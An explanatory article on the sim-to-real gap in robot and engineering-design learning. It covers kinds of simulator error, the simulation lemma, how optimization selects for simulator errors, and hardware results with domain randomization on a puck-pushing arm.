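# The sim-to-real gap in machine learning for engineering design: why policies trained in simulation can fail under real conditions

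## Simulators, policies and the three ways a simulator can be wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance that occurs when engineers take something trained or designed in a computer simulation and use it on a physical machine. A simulator is a program that computes a physical system's next state from its current state and the action taken, and the gap arises because this program only approximates the physics. Most of the research concerns robots, but the gap also occurs with drones, high-altitude balloons and wind farms.

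Engineers accept a simulator's approximations because learning by trial and error takes many trials, and each trial on hardware takes real time, occupies a machine and usually a person, and may break something. In their review *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) give safety, cost and speed as reasons to simulate, and add repeatability, since no two runs of a physical robot are quite the same. A simulator also allows experiments that hardware does not. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that an engineer can stage the same slipping grasp a thousand times, or restart from a saved instant with a different friction coefficient to see what changes the outcome.

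Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking controllers for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics card by simulating thousands of robots in parallel, then put the controllers on the physical machines. They describe the work as a cycle in which engineers train in simulation, test on hardware, correct what the simulator left out or got wrong, and train again. Simulation has not replaced hardware testing, however. Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Software Engineering for Robotics*, report that faults still appear in the field after extensive simulation, and that faults found in simulation often never occur in the field.

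Such a process can produce a policy or a design. A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. A design specifies the machine's shape and parts. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), for instance, AI agents design whole robots in simulation for a physical obstacle course. Engineers can retrain a policy and load the new version in minutes, but they have to build new hardware to fix a mistake in a design.

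### Training inside a simulator

A simulator keeps track of a state, which is a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and joint angles. Given a state and an action, it produces the next state, typically a small fraction of a second later. Because some influences are random, the general form is a probability distribution, the transition function

P_sim(next state | state, action).

The physical system has its own transition function, P_real, which nobody can write down in full. A deterministic simulator is the special case where P_sim assigns probability 1 to a single next state.

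Training also needs a score. After each step the program computes a reward, for example a positive number for moving at the commanded speed and a negative one for falling over. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually discounted:

J = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number just below 1. Its exact value matters more than one might expect. Seo and colleagues used 0.97 for walking and 0.99 for copying long human movements. At 0.97 a reward one hundred steps ahead counts for about 5% of its face value, and at 0.99 for about 37%.

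Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy with a high return. The algorithm runs the current policy in the simulator from many starting states, records the rewards, adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely, and repeats until the return stops rising. If all training takes place in simulation, the only return the algorithm computes is J_sim, the average return under P_sim, but the engineer wants a high J_real, the average return of the same policy under P_real.

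### Three quantities that go by the same name

Researchers use "the gap" for at least three different numbers, and a claim about one of them need not hold for the others.

Model error is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the physical system does. Aljalbout and colleagues, who call it the reality gap, define its main component as an average over the states and actions that occur on the real system:

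model error = average of D(P_sim, P_real)

where D is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A rough practical version needs only logged data. Engineers record a real run, feed the recorded actions into the simulator, and average the squared distance between the simulated states and the recorded ones. No reward enters into this calculation.

The drop in return is J_sim(policy) − J_real(policy), the same policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) define the sim-to-real gap this way in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, with any performance measure in place of return. Aljalbout and colleagues call this difference the performance gap and take its absolute value. Here, "sim-to-real gap" always means this loss of performance.

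Regret is the best return any policy could achieve on the real system minus the real return of the policy trained in the simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) both call this the "sim-to-real gap". This definition suits theory better than experiment, because for most machines nobody knows the best return a policy could achieve on the real system.

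Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard by a short metal ramp or a longer paved path. In the simulator, the ramp gives a return of 10 and the path gives 8, so training produces a policy that takes the ramp. The real ramp is slippery, so the robot slides off and the return is 0. The drop is 10 and the regret is 8, even though the simulator was wrong only about the ramp.

A different simulator might be correct about the ramp but wrong about how much battery charge each metre uses, so that every return comes out 3 too high. The ramp then earns 3 in simulation and the path earns 11. Training picks the path, which earns 8 in reality, so the drop is 3. The regret is zero because, although the simulator is wrong at every step the robot takes, the better route still has the higher simulated return.

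A policy that keeps the robot parked would score 0 in simulation and 0 in reality, so its drop is 0 but its regret is 8. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap, and read literally, this policy would meet it. A small drop is good only if the real score is also decent.

### How a small error can cost more than a large one

The yard is a toy, but feedback control offers a physical version in which the arithmetic fits on a few lines. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial that borrows its example from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, compares three models of a machine with an input u and an output y. Written as equations for the rate at which y changes, they are:

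- Model A: dy/dt = −y + 100u
- Model B: the same as A, except that the input first passes through two short lags of 0.025 seconds each
- Model C: dy/dt = +y + 100u

When models A and B receive a constant input of 1, both outputs climb to 100 along almost the same curve. With a little noise in the measurements, an engineer could hardly tell which model fits the data better. Model C's output grows without limit under the same input. Anyone judging by this test would call B an excellent model of A and C a useless one.

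A simple feedback rule, u = r − y, pushes harder the further the output y is from a target r. With this rule added, model A becomes dy/dt = −101y + 100r and model C becomes dy/dt = −99y + 100r. The correction is so strong that the sign that made C explode hardly matters. Both outputs settle within a few hundredths of a second, A about 1% below the target and C about 1% above. In model B the correction arrives late, so the output overshoots. The next correction is late as well, and the swings grow.

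An engineer who tuned this rule on model A would lose almost no performance on a machine like C, but might destroy a machine like B. Control engineers have a measure of difference for systems under feedback, the ν-gap, which runs from 0 to 1. The ν-gap is 0.02 between A and C and 0.89 between A and B, the reverse of what the first test suggested. With feedback a fifth as strong, however, model B settles. The harm from a model error therefore depends on the policy, and a lag generally harms an aggressive policy more than a gentle one.

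Machine-learning researchers ran into the same difficulty with simulators that they fit to data. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave it a name: the fitting procedure rewards accurate prediction, the user wants good control, and the two need not go together. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the work that followed and report that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, describe both directions. A policy may end up in the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, or it may act in such a way that the errors of a poor model never show. (Training has a tendency to produce the unlucky case, for reasons that need an explanation of their own.)

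Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of real dynamics is neither achievable nor necessary. They cite work in which a model that was accurate near high-return behavior did better than one with the same accuracy everywhere. That is encouraging for anyone with a limited measurement budget, though they would need some idea of where the high-return behavior lies.

### Parameter errors, missing effects and wrong disturbance statistics

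What an engineer can do about a model error depends on what sort of error it is.

A parameter error occurs when a simulator includes the right effect but gives it the wrong value. For example, a simulator may model friction in a drawer's runners but set the coefficient to half its true value, so a robot trained on the simulated drawer pulls too weakly on the real one. *Physical AI* treats such errors as repairable by calibration in principle. In practice, the correct values can be hard to determine. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where extra resistance could come from a heavier block, a rougher table or both, and the recorded motion may fit all three explanations.

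A missing effect is something that happens in reality but has no term in the simulator. *Physical AI* works through an imagined fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, the robots stall while pulling. In the rebuilt simulation, the approach matches the logs, but the drawer opens easily. Measurements with a force-sensing gripper reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. No friction coefficient can reproduce their effects, although one may seem to. A damper's resistance is proportional to speed, so an engineer who tests at a single speed could raise the simulated friction until the forces match. At twice the speed, the damper's resistance would double, but the simulated friction would stay the same. *Physical AI* therefore recommends checking a calibrated simulator at speeds and loads outside the data used to fit it.

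Modelers often leave effects out of a simulator deliberately. In a worked example in the US National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012), an analyst simulates an aluminum rod striking an aluminum plate and treats both as compressible fluids, leaving out the strength of the metal. This simplification is reasonable at high enough impact speeds, but the omission starts to matter when someone reuses the program at lower speeds.

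The remaining kind of error concerns disturbance statistics, which are the mean, spread, extremes, and correlation over time and space of an outside influence such as wind. Some of these influences are chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into entirely different outcomes. Aljalbout and colleagues give atmospheric turbulence as an example. No simulator can predict the gust that hits a drone at a given moment. At best, it can produce gusts with realistic statistics, and many simulators don't do that. According to the review, they tend to leave out random disturbances or reduce them to simple Gaussian noise, which misses the correlations.

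Two winds with the same mean and spread can carry a drone very different distances off course if their pushes are correlated differently over time. Suppose a simulator draws a new, independent random push from the wind 50 times a second. Over one second the pushes largely cancel, and their average has about one-seventh the spread of a single push. The pushes in a real gust that lasts the whole second do not cancel, so the drone can drift much farther.

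Aljalbout and colleagues group the causes of model error by whether they arise in the dynamics, the sensing, the actuators or the design of the overall system. Most of the physical causes in their list also fit the three kinds of error above.

| Cause | In a typical simulator | On the machine | Kind of model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, mass, inertia, aerodynamic coefficients | A fixed value for each | Values that are hard to measure and drift over time | Parameter error |
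| Links and joints | Perfectly rigid bodies, ideal joints | Bending, vibration, play in the gears | Missing effect |
| Contact | Contact at points, simplified friction | Surfaces that deform, stick, slip and separate | Missing effect, often with parameter error |
| Battery | Constant supply | Voltage that sags under load and with age, and takes motor torque down with it | Missing effect |
| Motors and their electronics | Torque at once and in proportion to the command | Lag, dead zones, hidden filters, current limits | Missing effect |
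| Wear and temperature | The same machine forever | Changing stiffness, play and motor performance | Missing effect |
| Uneven ground, debris, turbulence | Nothing, or Gaussian noise | Disturbances correlated in time and space | Wrong disturbance statistics |

The boundaries between these three kinds of error are not sharp. Chen and colleagues mention wind velocity alongside friction as a parameter to tune. That is reasonable if the wind holds steady during a run, but no single number correctly describes wind that varies.

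### Sensing, delay and numerical integration

Besides the transition function, a simulator needs a model of the sensor readings in each state. That model can be wrong in the same ways: the camera angle may be off by a degree, the program may leave out lens flare, or the simulated sensor noise may have the wrong statistics. The machine then moves as predicted, but the policy receives inputs unlike those it trained on.

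Delay is part of the dynamics. Da and colleagues note that most simulators apply actions instantly, while real mechanical parts respond late. At 50 commands a second, a 20-millisecond delay makes every command take effect one full step late. *Physical AI* explains that, to correct this, the simulated state must include commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. A simulator that leaves these commands out has a missing effect, and one with a delay of the wrong length has a parameter error.

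Numerical integration introduces some error even when the equations are perfect, because the equations of motion are continuous and a computer advances them in finite steps. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a page by a research group at Virginia Tech, lists numerical approximation as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside the inputs and the form of the model. Engineers can look for this error without touching the hardware. *Physical AI* suggests replaying successful simulated runs with a smaller time step and discarding any behavior that no longer succeeds. Smaller steps take more computing time, and so does greater fidelity, which is how closely a simulator or one of its parts reproduces the physics it stands for. A program that must simulate thousands of robots at once therefore can't have high fidelity.

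Finally, a simulated success may not be a real success, even where the physics is right. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the correct depth, which the program counts as success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Correcting this kind of error requires rewriting the test for success, because better physics would not help.

### What engineers do about it

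System identification means measuring a physical system to set the simulator's parameters. Engineers put the machine through test motions, record the results, and adjust the parameters until the simulator reproduces the recordings. A more cautious method is to compute how probable each set of parameter values is, given the data. The property being measured has to noticeably affect the test motions. For example, slow movement through free air reveals little about how quickly a motor responds.

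Domain randomization means training across many versions of the simulator with randomly varied parameters or disturbances. The program draws new values for friction, mass or delay, usually at the start of each run, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the best average return over all the versions. Chen and colleagues assume in their theory that the real system is one of those versions. Strictly speaking, this is false whenever the simulator leaves out an effect that is present in the real system.

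A residual model is a small model, trained on real data, that corrects the simulator's prediction of the next state by adding its own output. Engineers use one when the simulator lacks an effect that they can record but cannot easily write as an equation. The residual model may also compensate for a calibration mistake elsewhere in the system, in which case it fits the recorded motions for the wrong reason.

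Zero-shot transfer means using a policy on hardware with no further training there. *Push the Limit* (2026) uses the term this way for a sprinting policy transferred from simulation to a full-size humanoid robot "without any real-world fine-tuning". Such a policy can still depend on real data. *Physical AI* points out that engineers may already have used real measurements to set the simulator's parameters, reconstruct the scene, or choose which of several trained policies to put on the machine.

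## Why training on a wrong simulator magnifies its errors

A simulator that is nearly right at every step can still produce a policy that performs badly on the machine. Errors accumulate over the many steps of a run, because a small error early on changes everything after it. Training also compares a great many policies by their simulated return, and the highest scorers tend to be ones whose return the simulator overestimates. This selection effect arises only from optimization, whereas accumulated error affects any policy, even one picked at random.

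### How errors accumulate over a run

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how errors accumulate. It compares the same fixed policy in the simulator and on the real system. It assumes that both give the same reward, between 0 and R, for the same state and action, so that only the transitions differ. The lemma measures single-step error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most e, the simulator misplaces at most a fraction e of the probability in any one step.

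Let V_sim(s) and V_real(s) be the policy's average returns when it starts from state s. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ, the discount factor, times the average value of the next state. The rewards cancel when we subtract:

V_sim(s) − V_real(s) = γ × (average of V_sim under P_sim − average of V_real under P_real)

Adding and subtracting the average of V_sim under P_real splits the bracket into two parts:

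- The average of V_sim under P_sim minus its average under P_real. V_sim always lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so misplacing a fraction e of the probability changes its average by at most eR/(1 − γ).
- The average of V_sim − V_real under P_real. This is at most Δ, the largest difference between the two values in any state.

Therefore Δ ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which rearranges to

Δ ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the largest possible return is 100. A per-step error of e = 0.001 allows a loss of up to 9.9. An error of e = 0.01 allows a loss of up to 99, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

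1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because a longer run has more chances for error and each error can lose more return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes this quadratic dependence and adds that reward errors are less serious. With the γ of 0.97 that Seo and colleagues used for walking, an error of 0.001 allows a loss of about 3% of the maximum return instead of 10%. A shorter horizon gives errors less time to build up, but it also makes training ignore later consequences.

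The bound is too pessimistic when errors are large. At e = 0.05 it allows a loss of 495 out of a possible 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion, which lets the simulator misplace a fresh fraction e at every step even when there is no correctly placed probability left. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead, which after t steps is still at least (1 − e)^t. For R = 1 their bound is

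1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

which gives 9.0 for e = 0.001 and 49.7 for e = 0.01.

Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of systems that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible under the same assumptions. Both systems have a good state that gives a reward of 1 per time step and a bad state that gives 0 forever. One system stays in the good state, while the other moves to the bad state with probability e at each step. A walking robot is a similar case if it never falls in simulation and cannot get up after a fall in reality. At 50 time steps a second, it would fall after about 20 seconds on average if e = 0.001, and after about two seconds if e = 0.01.

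### Why feedback often keeps the loss far smaller

Most model errors are unlike an irreversible fall, but the lemma assumes that every error pushes in the most harmful direction and that the policy never recovers. Total variation also ignores how far apart two predictions are. If the simulator puts a foot at one exact spot and the real foot lands a millimetre away, the two distributions do not overlap, so e = 1 and the bound is uninformative. For continuous states, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

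Suppose a cart should stay at a mark on the floor, but a slight slope missing from the simulator pushes it 1 millimetre per step. If the policy replays a fixed list of actions, the cart will be a metre off after 1,000 steps. With the same model error, a policy that measures the position and removes a fifth of the deviation at each step will let the cart drift only 5 millimetres, where the correction equals the push.

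In linear quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. An engineer fits such a model to data and computes the best controller as if the model were exactly true. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if the model's parameters are off by at most ε, the extra cost on the real system is at most a constant times ε², so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains the square with a Taylor expansion. The slope of the cost is zero at the best controller, so a slightly wrong controller adds only a second-order amount. The same argument works wherever the cost is twice differentiable.

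The result holds only if ε is small enough for the controller to keep the real system stable. Otherwise, the control cost can be infinite. The limit on ε depends on the system, and the limits used in proofs are strict. A lemma in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) requires ε to be below 1/256 of the inverse fifth power of a number that measures the cost of controlling the system. If that number is 2, ε must be below about 0.0001. Real systems probably tolerate larger errors, but a large enough error can still make them unstable. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier controller that explicitly allows for model error. The guaranteed bound on its loss shrinks only in proportion to ε, but it holds for larger errors, and they conclude that robustness is worth having when uncertainty is moderate.

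Their theorem also applies only when the model has the right form but wrong parameter values. In the control example above, the lag that made a strong feedback rule unstable was missing from the model altogether, so the square law does not apply to it.

### How an optimizer selects for error

So far the policy has been fixed in advance. A trained policy is different, because the algorithm chose it for its simulated return. Lobel and Parr split its regret into three differences:

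regret = [J_real(best) − J_sim(best)] + [J_sim(best) − J_sim(trained)] + [J_sim(trained) − J_real(trained)]

Here "best" is the policy that performs best on the real system. If training has found the simulator's optimum, the middle bracket is zero or negative. Each outer bracket compares the same policy in simulation and on the real system, so the simulation lemma bounds it, and the regret is at most twice that bound. The last bracket is the drop in the trained policy's return from simulation to the real system, and choosing the policy by its simulated return tends to make that drop large.

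Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate policies whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator scores each policy at its true quality plus an error. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of quality, so the simulator is right on average across all candidates.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning candidate scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3, and its score is too high by the same amount.

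The simulator is still useful here. A candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average and the truly best one about 3.2, so the regret is a little under 1. What the engineer cannot do is believe the winning score. The same calculation with other error sizes gives:

| Standard deviation of the simulator's error | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true quality | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
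| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The least accurate simulator gives its winning candidate the highest score. Searching more candidates also widens the gap between the winner's simulated score and its true value. With a million candidates and an error of 1, the winner scores 6.9 in simulation, but its true value is 3.4.

Normal errors are mild, in that very large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that a bug in the contact model gives free energy to a few odd gaits. A longer search is then more likely to find one of those gaits, and the true quality of the winner can fall as the search goes on. (Physical designs have exploited simulators in this way too.)

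A policy can also exploit the same error many times in one run. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the largest discrepancy between simulation and reality is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's local error as the reward. Ordinary training still pushes the policy towards errors that raise the simulated return, even though it does not optimize for error directly.

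Their remedy is to look for the errors deliberately. In experiments on four control tasks, they fitted neural-network simulators to a million steps of data from a "real" environment, which was itself a conventional simulator, and then trained new policies entirely inside the fitted simulators. The new policies failed in three of the four tasks when a reward-seeking policy had gathered the data and the simulator was fitted for predictive accuracy. They came close to the best possible return in all four when an adversarial policy had gathered data in places the model predicted badly. In a separate test on a pendulum, the adversarial method had a higher average prediction error than the standard one (0.076 against 0.055), but less than half the error in the regions where the dynamics change sharply (0.081 against 0.178).

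The results fit the objective mismatch described earlier, but it is less clear how to use the method on hardware. At 50 steps a second, collecting a million steps would mean running a machine for about five and a half hours while steering it toward the conditions where its model is least accurate.

### Measuring the bias, and two tests on hardware

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the selection effect a name in robotics, the simulation optimization bias, and tried to estimate it. Their setting is domain randomization with a finite number n of randomly drawn simulators. The bias is

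average over draws of (the best score any policy reaches on the n simulators) − (the best average score any policy reaches over the whole distribution)

The bias can never be negative. The policy that is best over the whole distribution can be chosen on every draw, so the best score on a draw is at least as high as that policy's score on the same draw. Muratore and colleagues show that the bias does not grow, and normally shrinks, as n increases.

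Nobody can compute the bias directly, since that would take infinitely many simulators. The procedure estimates a related number, the optimality gap, which is how far a given policy falls short of the best one:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. Draw several fresh sets. On each, start from the candidate and train further to get a reference policy.
3. Run the candidate and the reference on every fresh simulator, with identical starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
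4. Resample these differences many times (a bootstrap) to get an upper confidence bound on their average.
5. If the bound is above a chosen threshold, draw more simulators and start again. Otherwise stop and keep the candidate.

The reference has trained on the simulators used for the comparison and the candidate has not, so the estimate is conservative. However, reinforcement learning often finds only a local optimum, so the reference sometimes does worse than the candidate. When this happens, the procedure substitutes a better reference if one is available and otherwise counts the difference as zero.

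Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two machines without further training. One machine tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers ran each policy 40 times on the ball machine, from eight starting positions, and 10 times on the cart. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two runs with the ball and in every run with the cart. Policies trained with randomization worked on the real machines in most cases.

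The comparison supports randomization more than it supports the estimator, because EPOpt, one of the randomized methods, also transferred without using the estimator. All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the ball machine, which the researchers attributed to unmodeled effects between the rack and a badly worn plastic gear. The estimator could not have revealed this problem, because none of the simulators it samples includes the wear.

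### How the loss grows with the size of the error

A second simulator cannot stand in for a worn gear, but it does let researchers set the size of a model error exactly. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that is a standard test problem in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They then ran it in copies of the simulator in which they had changed gravity, the length of the torso or the length of the thighs. The average returns, with the loss relative to the unchanged setting, were:

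| Quantity changed | Unchanged | 1.05× | 1.1× | 1.5× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 11,810 | 11,302 (4%) | 10,889 (8%) | 4,895 (59%) | 1,693 (86%) |
| Torso length | 11,810 | 11,474 (3%) | 10,544 (11%) | 5,924 (50%) | 4,802 (59%) |
| Thigh length | 11,810 | 11,607 (2%) | 9,930 (16%) | 8,037 (32%) | 4,006 (66%) |

A 5% error caused little loss in every case. Under a square law, doubling the error from 5% to 10% should quadruple the loss. The actual factors are about 1.8 for gravity, 3.8 for the torso and 9 for the thighs, so the square law is at best a rough guide for a machine that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

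Each "real" system here is the same program with one number changed, so the table covers only single parameter errors, not missing effects or sensor and motor delays. It also reports drops in return rather than regret. Perhaps no policy could run as fast under double gravity, in which case part of the 86% drop is not due to the policy.

Lin and Sun also swapped the roles, making the standard setting "reality" and the altered one the simulator, to test whether a wrong simulator is better than none. A policy trained only on a fixed set of recorded "real" data scored 8,376. Adding a simulator with gravity 5% too high raised the score to 10,967, while adding one with double gravity lowered it to 5,228. For all three kinds of change, simulators off by 5% or 10% improved the policy, and those off by 50% or more made it worse. When the simulator's thighs were twice as long, the policy scored 8,652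 in the simulator but 4,972 in "reality". Lin and Sun suspect that the unlimited simulated data swamped the recorded data, so that training favored whatever worked in simulation.

### Designs optimized through a learned simulator

A learned simulator is a neural network trained to imitate a conventional one. It can be much faster, and it has gradients, so an optimizer can compute how each small change to a design would alter the score. But it also adds its own errors to those of the conventional simulator, and the optimizer can exploit both. To see how much harm this does, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues optimized designs through learned simulators and then scored the results in the conventional ones (*Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, 2022).

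The network's errors did little harm. In one group of tasks, the optimizer shaped tools that guide falling water to a target. The network had trained only on scenes with one to four straight obstacles, yet the optimizer found working curved tools and mazes of up to 36 pieces. These designs scored 4% to 38% higher than those from a random-sampling search that used the original simulator directly, so the gain from having gradients was larger than the loss from the network's errors.

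Errors did accumulate. Longer simulations allow better designs because the water has time to settle, but design quality rose only up to about 225 steps and then fell. There was also a small selection effect, since the learned simulator slightly overrated designs made with it in the water-tool tasks.

Simulator errors matter more in designing airplane wings, because a small error in pressure can cause a large error in drag. The task was to minimize the drag of a wing profile while keeping its lift. With a single learned simulator, the optimizer produced a wing with a drag coefficient of 0.01919, slightly worse than the 0.01902 from DAFoam, a specialized solver. Allen and colleagues then trained five networks on separate fifths of the data and averaged their gradients. This ensemble produced a wing with a drag coefficient of 0.01898, as good as DAFoam's. It took 62 seconds on one graphics card,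 compared with 1,021 seconds for DAFoam on an eight-core workstation.

The selection example suggests why an ensemble helps. If five simulators have independent errors, a design that one overrates by accident is no more likely to be overrated by the others. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The top-scoring design of 1,000 then scores 3.6 and has a true value of about 3.0. With a single simulator, it scores 4.6 and has a true value of 2.3.

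Averaging the five networks reduces only the errors they do not share. All five learned from the same solver, so if the solver lacks a physical effect, averaging cannot restore it. The original programs also made errors. In the maze task, their simulated water sometimes stuck between obstacles for no physical reason, and Allen and colleagues judged the learned simulator's version more realistic. They built none of the designs, so they measured the gap between two simulators, not the gap between simulation and reality.

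### What theory guarantees, and when

Despite these mechanisms, there are proofs that a policy trained only in simulation will do well in reality, but they rest on the assumption that the real system belongs to the family of simulators used in training.

Chen and colleagues proved such results for domain randomization. Over a run of H steps, the regret grows only like the cube of log H if the family is finite and its members are clearly distinguishable, and like √H for broader families. The policy needs memory because it has to work out from what has happened so far which simulator it seems to be in, and act accordingly. Mistakes must also be reversible, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Without that condition, as with a robot that cannot get up after a fall, the regret can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

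Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object that the earlier result for large families holds only if randomization has a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator very close to the real system, which rarely happens when parameters vary continuously. They study linear systems with noisy, incomplete measurements and replace domain randomization with robust adversarial training, which seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across the family. They prove that this policy's regret grows like √H, and that for any policy there is some family on which regret grows at least that fast.

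Under this guarantee, a run 100 times as long has about 10 times the total regret, so the average regret per step falls to about a tenth. A fixed policy with a constant model error would keep adding regret at the same rate. The policy with memory avoids this because it keeps learning about the system during the run. However, the guarantee has demanding conditions, including that the real system must settle by itself when nobody controls it, which rules out an upright pole.

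Both proofs depend on the assumption that some setting of the simulated parameters matches the real system. When the simulator omits an effect, as with the drawer's damper, no setting does, and a policy with memory can only adapt as if one of the simulated parameters had an unusual value. Muratore and colleagues make the same assumption for their estimator and write that no method can yet estimate how well a policy will transfer to a system from an unknown distribution.

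The simulation lemma covers effects missing from the simulator, because it depends on the size of the error at each step, not its cause. But an engineer who does not know that an effect exists cannot quantify that error without measuring the machine.

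## A robot arm pushing a puck, with and without randomized physics

The proofs in the previous section assume that the real system belongs to the family of simulators used in training. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) tested policies trained on such a family on hardware, without knowing whether the assumption held. They trained one policy to push a puck across a table in a fixed simulator and others in simulators with randomly varied physics, then ran all of them on the same physical arm. The task is easy by present standards, but two of the policies differ only in the randomization, so comparing them isolates its effect.

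### The task and the results

The arm has seven joints, and the puck weighs about 0.2 kg. The puck and its target start at random places within a 30-cm square, and a run succeeds if the puck ends within 7 cm of the target. Motion-capture cameras track the puck, so the policy receives positions and speeds, not images. The policy sets new target angles for the joints about 25 times a second. The reward is 0 while the puck is at the target and −1 otherwise.

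Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator. When they sent the same commands to the real and the simulated arm, the joints followed clearly different paths. For the randomized policies they drew new values for 95 parameters at the start of every run, from these ranges:

| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each link of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
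| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 N·s/m |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Gains of the joint controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Average extra delay between actions | 1 to 8 ms, on top of 40 ms |

The actual delay also varied from step to step, and the simulator added noise to every sensor reading. Each policy trained on about 100 million simulated steps, which took eight hours on 100 processor cores.

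| Policy | Simulator in training | Success in randomized simulators (100 runs) | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Fixed | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| No memory | Randomized | 83% | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Also receives the last eight states and actions | Randomized | 87% | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Recurrent memory | Randomized | 91% | 25 of 28 (89%) |

The first two rows are the controlled comparison. Ten and twelve trials are few, but if the two policies were equally good, all eight successes would fall to the randomized one by chance in only about one in 650 experiments.

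Peng and colleagues tested every policy in the randomized simulators, including the one that scored 51%, which had trained in a fixed simulator. That policy presumably did better in its own simulator, in which case its success rate fell by more than 51 percentage points on the real arm. The 51% is also an average, so it may combine simulators where the policy nearly always succeeded with others where it always failed.

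### What a policy can learn from its own pushes

Memory might help a policy handle differences in friction. A puck released at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. At half a metre per second, it slides 13 cm if μ is 0.1 and 3 cm if μ is 0.4. A policy without memory receives the same input in both cases, so it pushes both pucks the same way. It can push again after observing where the puck stopped, and this feedback probably explains much of its success on the real arm. But its next push will have the same kind of error. A policy with a memory of the push and the slide has enough information to estimate μ.

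The best policy used a recurrent network, whose internal numbers carry over from one step to the next. Nobody told it the friction or asked it to estimate anything. Training simply favored whatever internal summary of past states and actions led to better pushes. (A second network, which predicted returns during training, did receive the true parameters. The robot does not need that network.)

The hardware evidence for memory is weaker than the evidence for randomization. If the recurrent policy were no better than the one given the last eight steps, a difference as large as 25 of 28 against 14 of 20 would arise about one time in ten. Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023) do support the general idea in *DiAReL*, where they argue that randomization produces better policies only if the policy can infer the varied dynamics from what it observes. In their tests on a two-joint reaching task,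 in simulation and on a real arm, a policy given running estimates of the disturbances held its target more steadily than policies without them.

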